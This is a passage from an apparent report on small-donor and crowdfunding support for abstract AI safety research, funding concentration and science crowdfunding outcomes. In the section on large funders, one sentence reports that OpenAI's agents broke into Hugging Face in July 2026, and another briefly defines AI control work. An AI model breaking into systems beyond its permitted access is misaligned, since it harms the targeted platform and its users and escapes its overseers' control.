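# Small donors, crowdfunding and the funding of low-salience risk research

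## What small-donor funding is, and what makes a risk low in salience

Small donors pay for a great deal of charity and some science, but for very little research on dangers that are abstract or without precedent. Theoretical work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), for example, gets most of its money from a few foundations and very rich people. In this report, a "small donor" is a person who gives at most a few thousand dollars and employs no staff to choose grants. A "large funder" is a foundation or very rich person able to sustain or close an organisation with a single decision. Many people fall between the two.

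Two appeals for money show how differently the public can respond. In March 2015 a genetic test showed that Charlotte Gray, a four-year-old in Los Angeles, had a form of Batten disease, an inherited disorder that destroys the brain. Her younger sister Gwenyth had it too. Their mother, Kristen Gray, wrote in *Our Story* (2015) that a geneticist told the family Charlotte would go blind, lose the ability to move and die between the ages of 6 and 12. The parents opened a campaign on Experiment.com, a website where people ask the public to pay for research. One sentence on the campaign page describes the science, which covers gene therapy, cell therapy and small-molecule drugs. Most of the rest is about the girls. Charlotte likes singing and gymnastics, and on her first day at school she waved goodbye and never looked back. The page lists 2,083 backers. *Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann,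 Franzoni and Shafi, 2019) reports that the site's Batten project raised over $2.6 million against a target of $1 million.

The other appeal was on Manifund, a website where anyone can fund proposals for charitable projects. Rapoport, who has a doctorate in pure mathematics, posted *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)* there to fund work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Rapoport offered to write a readable account of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly, and then to establish a major result or definition within it. Most of the money would have covered living costs during the work. The page shows $0 raised and no comments.

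The comparison is uneven and supports only limited conclusions. The girls' father is a film producer who enlisted his Hollywood network, as Lee reported in *Hollywood producer raises money to save daughters from rare brain disorder*. Supporters included Jennifer Garner and Dwayne Johnson. Rapoport had no such network, admitted having no particular track record beyond the doctorate, and listed among the likely causes of failure that the whole framework might be the wrong one.

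Price, at least, does not explain the result. Dovetail, a small group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave), offered a ten-week fellowship in 2025 that could be extended to a full year (Dovetail, 2025). Dovetail's *Research Fellowship (2026)* pays at a rate of £36,000 a year. The Batten total would pay one fellow at that rate for about fifty years.

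The backers of the Gray campaign also got a visible result. By June 2016 Charlotte had become the first patient in the world to enrol in a trial of an experimental therapy, according to Global Genes' *Parents Fund Breakthrough Therapy That May Treat Daughters' Fatal Brain Disorder* (2016). In a *Letter to the Board* (2026) of a California state agency that funds medical research, the trial's former lead investigator confirms having treated a first group of children. But the crowd's money was not enough to finish developing the therapy. The Charlotte and Gwenyth Gray Foundation's *Letter to the Board* (2026) asks the same agency to help pay for the next trial, and says that partial or milestone-based funding would be welcome.

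Rapoport's proposal can be called abstract safety work, meaning research that aims to prevent harm from AI and produces theory, methods or measurements rather than a visible product or direct help to a person. The category is wider than pure mathematics. The 60 alignment projects that the British government's AI Security Institute chose to fund also came from learning theory, economics and cognitive science. From a donor's point of view, the abstract projects among them all produce a paper if they succeed.

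### How small sums reach research

The Grays used crowdfunding, an open call for money from the public for a named project, usually online. On Experiment.com, as Sauermann and colleagues describe it, a researcher writes a page with a question, a budget and a target. The site's staff check that the question is clear and that the researcher has some expertise. The campaign then typically stays open for 30 to 45 days. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the site charges backers, the people who have pledged money, only if the project reaches its target by the deadline. This protects backers from paying for half an experiment, but a researcher who asks for slightly too much gets nothing. Some platforms therefore use a flexible model, in which the researcher keeps whatever the campaign raises.

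The first donors to a crowdfunding campaign are rarely strangers. *A Guide to Scientific Crowdfunding* (Vachelard, Gambarra-Soares and colleagues, 2016) advises researchers to begin with family, friends and colleagues, who already trust them, and to treat crowdfunding as a marketing campaign. This is difficult for researchers whose strength is proving theorems.

People who donate to an organisation, by contrast, support a charity or a general cause, usually with no deadline or target, and the charity's staff decide which research to pay for. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because charities also run appeals for particular goals. The Beyond Batten Disease Foundation's *Be Project*, for example, raised $6 million towards a clinical trial for the juvenile form of the disease. The couple who founded that charity in 2008 also had a daughter with the diagnosis.

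In a pooled fund, many donors put money into one pot, and the fund's managers divide it among organisations and individuals the donors may never have heard of. In 2025 the software engineer Jaeson Booker proposed one for AI safety that would take contributions from $10 a month. The proposal's page on Manifund, *The AI Safety Research Fund*, sets a minimum of $25,000 in pledges to begin work and a goal of $100,000. The plan also counts on "anchor donors" who give $10,000 to $25,000 each, well above the small donor's range. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), another pooled fund, founded in 2023 by JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, concentrates on urgent funding gaps.

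Any of these routes can include matching, in which a sponsor promises to top up what other people give. AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers enter the field, told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match their gifts dollar for dollar until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 left to claim. Under a plain match like this one, a single gift of $1,000 attracts as much matching money as a hundred gifts of $10. Quadratic funding instead divides a pool of matching money, put up in advance by a sponsor, using a formula that rewards the number of contributors more than the size of their gifts. Under either rule, the matching money usually comes from a large funder.

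### Public goods and free-riding

The standard explanation among economists for why people give too little to research of any kind is free-riding, which means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Free-riding is a problem for public goods, such as street lighting, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Safety research is close to a public good. If a theorem helps engineers keep a powerful AI system under control, everyone the system might have harmed benefits, and nobody can restrict that benefit to those who paid the mathematician. Even unselfish people can free-ride, because a person can want the research to happen and still reason, correctly, that a gift of $50 will almost certainly not decide whether it does.

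Free-riding is not a full explanation, because the Grays' backers could have done it too. Anyone who wished the girls well could have left the giving to the other 2,082 people. But the Batten campaign had two organisers, the girls' parents, who could not leave it to others. They had as strong a private reason as anyone could have to do months of unpaid work for a treatment that would also help other families. Abstract safety work seldom has anyone in that position. Donors know that the person with the most to gain from a particular campaign tends to be the researcher who wants the salary.

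### Four meanings of "low salience"

The other common explanation is psychological. Salience is how readily something comes to mind unprompted and how much it weighs against other concerns. A low-salience risk is a danger that few people think about unprompted, because it is abstract, distant, statistical or unprecedented. Polls can measure concern with or without prompting. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list of answers. In other polls, researchers name a danger and ask people how much it worries them. A danger that worries many people when a pollster names it can still be rare in answers to the open question.

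"Low salience" also runs together four separate conditions, and each would need a different remedy.

In the simplest case, the public has not heard of the risk. Batten disease was in this position in 2015. The campaign's own *Frequently Asked Questions about Batten Disease* reports fewer than 10 living children with the sisters' variant. Publicity is the obvious remedy, and it worked for this family, so obscurity alone evidently does not prevent fundraising, at least for people with access to film stars.

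A risk can also be low in salience because people who would call it serious if asked do not feel it and rarely think about it. Job loss is a useful comparison because people can picture this technological danger in their own lives. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27%, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. A worker can imagine being called into a meeting and laid off. Loss of control over some future AI system has no date or named victim, so a campaign page has no individual like Charlotte to present to donors.

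A third possibility is that people do fear the risk but cannot picture the research. Someone who is afraid of cancer has a vague image of what a gift buys, such as a laboratory or a drug. Abstract safety work offers no such image, and even its practitioners struggle to provide one. Alex Altair writes in *Work with me on agent foundations*, an advertisement for a research assistant, "I find it quite difficult to concisely communicate what my research is about." One of the sample projects starts from the internal model principle, a result in control theory. Roughly, a device that regulates something perfectly must contain a model of what it is dealing with. The project is to show that a device that regulates only approximately must still contain an approximate model. Such a theorem would be relevant to AI because it would help establish what any competent system must represent internally. Explaining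 this takes a paragraph, which a donor browsing a website may not read.

Finally, people may understand roughly what the research is but be unable to judge whether it is any good. Sauermann and colleagues describe this gap in knowledge between trained scientists and "citizen" funders as a difficulty for science crowdfunding in general. In AI safety, the problem extends well beyond casual donors. When Manifund launched a programme that gives chosen individuals budgets to grant, it explained that donors who care about the long-term future had no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, "just a mass of opaque, hard-to-evaluate research orgs". Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, recommended a project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, in a newsletter. He conceded that he did not know much about the merits of that line of research and was relying on the supervisor's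 reputation. The project was seeking $6,400 and had raised nothing at that point.

Specialists do better but still face the problem. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grantmaker wrote that some of the exploratory alignment research the organisation supports has a low chance of success but might be critical if events go badly. A sensible grant for such work will usually look like a failure afterwards, so it is hard to learn from results who is worth backing.

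The Batten case complicates this last explanation. Few of the 2,083 backers can have known enough to compare gene therapy with small-molecule drugs, but they gave anyway. Vachelard and colleagues write that people need to like a project more than they need to understand it. Perhaps, then, donors' inability to judge research reduces giving mainly when they have no other reason to give. The Batten page featured two children, and sympathy for them gave backers a reason. A page about infra-Bayesianism can offer only technical merits that visitors cannot assess.

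### AI is no longer obscure

Ten years ago, the first two conditions, ignorance and indifference, might have been enough to explain why the public gave so little to AI safety. They are much weaker explanations in late 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. An October poll, covered by Scripps News in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

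About 100 million American adults, or 38 per cent, share this concern. If one in ten thousand of them gave $100 a year, they would raise $1 million, enough for around twenty salaries at Dovetail's rate. Booker's case for a new fund rests on a similar hunch. In the comments on his proposal, he guesses, without giving data, that AI safety could raise ten times as much from people who are growing worried about AI but lack the knowledge or an easy way to act.

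Some indifference remains. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the November midterm elections, so a worry that people voice when a pollster raises it may still carry little weight the rest of the time. But the details of the Quinnipiac University Poll suggest that people find the research hard to picture. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The larger group has no particular reason to see theorems about agents as the answer. The same poll found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Many worried people may naturally want a law and never think of donating to a mathematician.

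For AI safety, the two most important obstacles are probably that the public cannot picture the research and cannot judge it. More publicity about the danger would do little to remove either. How much of the shortage of small gifts comes from these obstacles, how much from free-riding, and how much from the fact that few researchers ask the public for money? Could a refund contract, a matching formula, a trusted delegate, payment for finished results or a tax pay for abstract safety work without leaving it dependent on a few large funders?

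## Who pays for AI safety research, large funders and small donors

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for more AI safety research than anyone else. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011, and their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Global health and farm animal welfare take a large part of its budget, but its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

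Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about sixty times the total given by the 2,083 backers of the Batten campaign.

Redwood Research, a laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start, has also grown with its funding. Redwood is known for work on AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of a system that may be acting against its operators. Smith reports that Redwood received $36 million in November 2025. Less than a year later, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for the following two years. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure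 "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

Some of the money goes to more abstract work. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Rapoport asked for living costs to do broadly similar mathematics and raised nothing from the public.

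The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and has panels of recommenders divide it. The fund also provided the matching money that AI Safety Camp offered its donors. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, plans to give at least $1 billion this year, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Only part of that is for safety. One of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", where Berger sees an overlap with his own organisation's grants, but another is using AI against disease.

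Older foundations have mostly not funded AI safety research. The wiki page *Longtermist Funders* describes the $14.8 billion Hewlett Foundation as interested mainly in AI and cybersecurity, not in alignment.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

The newest source of funding is the wealth of people who work at AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In October, Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* valued the company's pledge at $48 billion, but at the November valuation it would be worth about $75 billion. The company's pledged shares are to go to a public benefit fund, a description that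 could cover almost any charitable purpose.

Berger forecasts that this new money will come to around $40 billion a year. He starts from a May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, this would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds up. He compares the annual sum to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

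The spending rate is the weakest part of this forecast. American law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year, and spending at that rate would halve the figure. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, have no minimum payout. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of the money would pass through Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

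Even so, a small fraction of the forecast amount would change the field. If 1% of $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million annually, more than Coefficient Giving committed to its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025.

### How concentrated the money is

The most detailed public attempt to measure how concentrated the funding is comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic who regards much of the field as a campaign to spread fear. Weiss-Blatt's map, published in October 2026, traces about $2.88 billion in funding and attributes about 71% of it to Coefficient Giving. A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured, an account that Open Philanthropy disputed (Fortune, 2025). The figure at that time was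 more than $1 billion, from donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The 2026 total includes money that funders expect to give as well as money they have already given, so it overstates what the field has received. Coefficient Giving's 71 per cent share is more believable. Seventy-one per cent of $2.88 billion is about $2.04 billion. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025, plus what it expects to give in 2026, come to just over $1.5 billion. Grants made before 2024, which those figures leave out, could plausibly account for much of the difference.

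The conclusion also holds even if $1 billion of the sum attributed to Coefficient Giving is projected and should not count. The organisation would then have supplied $1.04 billion of $1.88 billion, or about 55%. Unpublished donations could change the result more. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, compiles its entries from public sources, so it probably omits private gifts from rich individuals. Weiss-Blatt would also have difficulty counting them. This gap will probably grow as Anthropic's employees begin to sell their shares.

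Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they gave away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

### How much small donors give

To estimate the small-donor share directly, one would add up the gifts below a few thousand dollars to organisations that ask the public for donations. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. A fundraiser's total doesn't show the small-donor share, because it combines gifts of $50 with gifts of $500,000 and often includes a match from a large funder. Pooled funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund make the estimate harder, since they also combine gifts of every size.

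Without such a count, it is still possible to estimate the share roughly. If twenty organisations each raised $500,000 a year in small gifts, they would bring in $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The real share is probably lower, because $500,000 each is probably generous. AI Safety Camp was still trying to claim its last $50,000 of matching money in early 2026, and the $6,400 project that Austin Chen recommended had raised nothing when he wrote. A proper count could change this guess, but small donors would have to give ten times the assumed total to supply even a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving.

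A million people would have to give $100 each to reach that tenth. That is about 1% of the American adults who are very concerned about AI threatening human survival, if the Quinnipiac University Poll's percentages hold for the whole country.

Small donors' share of funding can also fall while they give as much as before. For example, $5 million a year from small donors would have equalled 3% of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2024, but would equal only about 0.5% in 2026.

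A share of the whole field's money is a slightly misleading measure for abstract work, however, because much of the new money pays for things that theorists do not need. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger budgets for computing power and for salaries that can compete for top talent. At the rate Dovetail pays its fellows, $10 million would support around two hundred people. That is a trivial amount compared with a large laboratory's budget, but it could fund a substantial part of agent foundations if small donors spent it there.

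Some donors, such as an AI company employee with $50,000 to spare, fall between small donors and large funders. Booker's proposed fund would rely on them as anchor donors. They may do more than small donors to reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, because so many people now have AI shares to sell.

### Where a worried public sends its money

Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Those who want to act can donate to research, election campaigns, or grassroots groups that try to organise the public.

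Grassroots groups, which would seem the natural choice for someone who wants a law, report a shortage of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls them very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. This includes both ordinary charities and 501(c)(4)s, groups named after a section of the tax code that may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Vael Gates has an interest in the claim, having founded the grassroots group Humans in Control in January 2026, and most of the organisations in the roundup wrote their own descriptions. But other evidence also suggests a shortage. When PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, appealed for funds in 2026, it had enough money to last until October. Its largest protest, which it describes as the largest on AI safety up to that point, drew 300 people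 in London.

Humans in Control aims its work at the general public and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. Yet it posted an appeal for donors and volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. This is sensible, since readers there already care about the issue, but it means the group is raising money from the same few thousand people as the research groups.

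Elections have attracted much more money. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races for both parties by mid-October 2026. Guardrails Alliance, backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. It divides this between a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found in its filings that it had spent $28.4 million by mid-October and reported no new donations in the latest quarter.

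Little of the pro-safety money appears to come from small donors. Federal committees must name people who give more than $200 and may report the rest as a lump sum, so in principle anyone can separate small donations from large ones. Neither Curi nor Hashim and Irwin do this for their totals, and 501(c)(4)s do not have to name their donors publicly. But the donors these reporters describe are researchers at AI laboratories, the head of a cryptocurrency investment fund and Anthropic, which backs a group called Public First. Public First gave $3 million in a single transfer to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long worked on AI safety. If Guardrails Alliance had raised all its money in gifts of $200 or less, it would have needed at least 58,500 donors, about two hundred times the number of people at PauseAI's London protest.

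A similar group of people paid for Alex Bores's unsuccessful primary campaign for Congress in New York. Bores defended the right of states to regulate AI. OpenAI's president opposed him, but the company's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to him and to groups on the same side, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

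Campaigns have some advantages over research in attracting modest gifts. The law limits direct gifts to a candidate for Congress to $3,500 per person per election, so a donor who gives the maximum has given as much as a billionaire can give directly. Research gifts have no such limit, and someone who gives $3,500 to an alignment group knows that a foundation may give it ten thousand times as much. An election also has a date and a winner, and a donor can explain it to a friend in one sentence.

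Worry about AI has not yet led the public to give much money. Most of the visible political money comes from people who know the technology through their work, and they are also the most likely new donors to research.

### The case against depending on a few funders

If thirty to sixty people choose most of the grants, their shared assumptions determine which research exists. Smith notes that many of Coefficient Giving's early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism, and Berger says the organisation still pays for much of that movement's infrastructure. It therefore supports both the laboratories and many of the places where people learn to think about what laboratories should do. A mathematician whose approach these grantmakers find unpromising has few other places to apply. The grantmakers may be right, but if they are wrong, hardly anyone else can correct the mistake.

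Limited staff time creates another funding gap. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants for a year or two, and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its work. A grantmaker responsible for more than $17 million a year cannot spend a week on a request for $6,400, however good it is. Small projects may therefore go unfunded even as total funding grows, and this is probably where small donors could add the most.

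The field's main funders are also exposed to the price of AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and employees of the leading AI companies have much of their wealth in AI. Coefficient Giving also has AI investments and has promised future equity from them to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Chen asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher.

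Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this may not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is a reasonable reply for work on the dangers of next year's models, but it is less convincing for theory, which takes years to produce and would benefit most from a long pause in progress. A crash could cut off theorists' salaries just when they had time to finish their work.

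The same investments can create conflicts of interest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is an observer on the company's board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its methods. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that three downgrades suggest SaferAI is not simply being friendly, but it argues that such an arrangement would have to be disclosed in medicine, whatever the results, while no regulator requires this in AI safety.

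Bass (2026), a critic writing on the social network X, takes the charge much further. Bass alleges that Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and concludes that evaluators in the wider network of grantees are effectively on Anthropic's payroll. That conclusion does not follow, because a foundation that owns shares in a company does not control what its grantees publish about that company, and it can sell the shares. But a grantee that depends on one funder has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and the public cannot easily tell whether this has ever affected a report.

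If Bass's figures are right, then even after an 80% fall the shares would be worth about $1.5 billion, three times their value in early 2025. Such a fall would not end the foundation's giving, but the shares would be worth less than Coefficient Giving expects to give to all causes in 2026.

Funders can also stop giving for reasons unrelated to the value of the work. *Longtermist Funders* records that FTX's collapse in 2022 removed a major planned source of money for this kind of research. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security similarly took a major source of money from an older field. Where there are many funders, a project that loses one can look for another, but an organisation that loses a funder providing 70% of its budget would usually have to close or shrink.

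### The case for large funders

Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An Experiment.com campaign usually takes a month or more after the researcher has written the page and gathered an audience. But when fewer people approve a grant, fewer have a chance to notice a mistake, so some of the speed comes from giving up the independent judgement that critics want.

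Large funders can also commit money for long enough that people can leave other jobs, whereas donors who give once to a good campaign cannot guarantee a salary for the third year. For example, Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, and says the money will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity.

Expertise matters even more for abstract work, because outsiders find it hard to judge. Berger argues that the early bets on AI safety "have aged really well". He has an interest in saying so, but the record supports him on at least one point. Coefficient Giving took the subject seriously about ten years ago, when most people found it strange, and in 2026 OpenAI asked a laboratory that Coefficient Giving had funded to examine a real failure. Small donors voting in 2016 would almost certainly have sent the money elsewhere.

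Berger's broader argument is that philanthropy should pay for things with a strong ethical case but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them. On this view, large funders are needed because the public isn't interested, and making the field depend on popular appeal would defeat the purpose. The argument is persuasive about who should pay first for an unfamiliar idea, but weaker as a defence of relying on one main funder once the idea is familiar. By late 2026, most Americans are familiar with the danger, if not the research.

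It also leaves open whether the new AI money will add real independence. Anthropic has many employees, and some may back researchers whom the established grantmakers would reject. But their wealth rises and falls together. If they give their money to Coefficient Giving, which Smith expects to be one of the two main vehicles for it, the number of donors will grow but the same few dozen people will still make the decisions. Small donors, who now contribute almost nothing, are one of the few groups whose ability to give does not depend mainly on the price of AI shares.

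## What gets funded on science crowdfunding platforms

Experiment.com, the site the Gray family used, opened in May 2012 and is the largest crowdfunding platform devoted to research. Its campaigns are the best available evidence of what small donors will pay for when a scientist asks them directly. Most of the successful campaigns are small, involve living things, and cover equipment or travel for someone who already has a job or a place at a university.

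### A campaign from start to finish

According to dkNET's *Resource Summary Report* (2026), an entry in a directory of scientific resources, a project needs a clear research question, and the researcher must be able to share the process and results. A theorist could meet both conditions. Reviewers comment on the draft page, and a staff member then holds a video call with the researcher to predict how many backers the project will need.

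In its notes for one such call, Experiment (2019) works from a target of $4,850. People who know the research team tend to give more than strangers do, so the company assumes an average gift of $25 to $100. The project therefore needs 49 to 194 backers. About one visitor in a hundred makes a pledge, so the page needs 4,900 to 19,400 views during the 30-day campaign. The researcher can use the daily count to see whether the project is on course.

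Under the all-or-nothing rule, pledges of $4,849 would bring the researcher nothing. If pledges reach the target, Experiment charges backers the day after the campaign ends. It takes a 5% fee from successful campaigns only, as Crowdfund Insider's *Experiment, a Scientific Research Crowdfunding Platform, Trends on AngelList* reported when the site was new.

The researcher can post "lab notes", or updates on the work, during and after the campaign. Backers usually get nothing else. Only 11% of the campaigns that Sauermann and colleagues studied offered a reward, such as a visit to the laboratory or the chance to name a shark.

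### What researchers ask for

Sauermann and colleagues examined 725 campaigns, nearly all of those that started and finished on Experiment between May 2012 and August 2015, and found that 48% reached their targets. The success rate for competitive grants at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was 23% in 2014. This comparison overstates crowdfunding's advantage, because researchers on Experiment sought much smaller sums, with a median target of $3,500.

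Of the 725 campaigns, 51% listed biology among their fields, 32% ecology and 25% medicine. These shares overlap because researchers could choose up to five fields. The study grouped any field with less than 5% of campaigns under "other". Computer science is not reported separately, so it presumably accounted for no more than 36 campaigns.

The average budget was about $7,800. Of this, 60% went to equipment, materials and services, 16% to travel, and 11% to pay for other people, such as research assistants. Campaign creators set aside 3%, or roughly $230, for their own pay. More than 80% of them worked or studied at an educational institution, so most probably had another way to cover their living costs. They were asking for the extra cost of one project, such as a flight or a batch of DNA sequencing.

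This arrangement suits biologists, who may need only a few thousand dollars to turn an idea into an experiment, but it suits theorists badly. A mathematician with a university post can prove theorems without crowdfunding, while one without a post needs a salary, which creators on Experiment hardly ever requested. Rapoport had no such post and wanted living costs for work on infra-Bayesianism.

The 3% figure reflects what researchers asked for. It does not prove that backers dislike paying salaries, because Sauermann and colleagues did not test whether campaigns with more pay in the budget failed more often. Some researchers may have guessed that a salary would put people off, and others may not have needed one.

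### How much one campaign changes the totals

The Batten campaign distorts the totals from these years because it raised $2,641,086, about 60% of the $4.37 million raised by all successful campaigns. Successful campaigns raised $12,652 on average, or about $5,000 excluding Batten, and the median was $3,105.

The 2,083 backers listed on the Batten campaign page also gave unusually large sums, averaging $1,268 each. That is more than twelve times the $100 that Experiment expects from people who know the researcher. An average that high usually reflects a few very large gifts, so the site's greatest success may have relied partly on donations far larger than a small donor could afford.

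Most unsuccessful campaigns fell far short of their goals. The study's averages imply that about 380 unsuccessful campaigns attracted a total of some $240,000 in pledges, or roughly $640 each. Letting those researchers keep the pledges, as some other platforms do, would have helped them very little.

### What predicted success

Sauermann and colleagues used regression to find out which campaigns did well. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one feature while holding the other measured features constant. Their main outcome was whether a campaign reached its target, and because this is a yes-or-no outcome, they report the results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 48% chance means odds of 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92. An odds ratio of 2 doubles these odds to about 1.85, which is a 65% chance, while a ratio below 1 means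 a lower chance.

The fullest version of the analysis, which also allows for scientific field, region and the age of the platform, gives these results:

| Feature of the campaign | Odds ratio for reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Creator posted updates before the deadline | 3.77 |
| Lead creator is a student below doctoral level (compared with an associate or full professor) | 3.09 |
| At least one endorsement | 2.70 |
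| Rewards for backers | 2.30 |
| Video | 1.70 |
| Lead creator is a woman (compared with a man) | 1.54 |
| Three or more publications listed | 0.86 (no clear relationship) |
| More words suggesting risk | 0.99 per point (no clear relationship) |
| Larger target | 0.50 per unit of the natural logarithm |

Updates have the strongest relationship with success, but this doesn't show that posting one would nearly quadruple a campaign's odds, since a researcher who takes the trouble to write updates is probably also e-mailing their contacts about the campaign.

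Among creators at educational institutions, 61% of students below doctoral level reached their funding targets, compared with 33% of associate and full professors. Part of the gap arises because students ask for less, but some of it remains after controlling for the target. Backers may enjoy helping students. Professors may also turn to crowdfunding with ideas that the usual funders have already rejected, in which case their lower success rate would be little evidence of how backers view experience.

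Publication records matter a great deal in ordinary grant applications, but listing specific papers made no clear difference to a campaign's success. Creators who only mentioned their record or linked to a list of papers had about half the odds of success. Campaigns that listed specific papers were much more likely to have press coverage, perhaps because science journalists look for the same signs of quality as scientists do.

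Campaigns described in riskier language did no worse, which is mildly encouraging for abstract safety work, where the chance of failure is often high. But the measure is crude. It counts words such as "might", "uncertain" and "failure", which can reflect a cautious writing style as well as a high chance of failure.

Schäfer, Metag, Feustle and Herzog (2018), in *Selling science 2.0*, analysed 371 projects on eleven English- and German-language platforms and also found that projects with low targets were more likely to succeed. Success was also more likely for projects whose pages used pictures and humour, and for those on platforms reserved for science rather than general ones.

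Both studies therefore suggest that crowdfunding favours researchers whose work is easy to present. Physics Today's *Scientists experiment with crowdfunding* describes an astronomer, Hamilton, whose campaign covered three-quarters of an airfare after "a heck of a lot of work". Hamilton found the subject "hard to pitch": cataclysmic variables, pairs of stars in which one pulls matter from the other and the system flares up. An appealing subject does not guarantee funding either. The Intergalactic Travel Bureau, in which actors playing travel agents recommend holidays on other planets, raised $506, about a third of its goal, although its humour and pictures should have made it easy to promote.

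### The price of a year's research

The relationship between a campaign's funding target and its chance of success matters most for anyone who needs a salary. Suppose employing a researcher for a year costs $150,000. How would the chance of success change if the target rose from the median of $3,500 to that amount?

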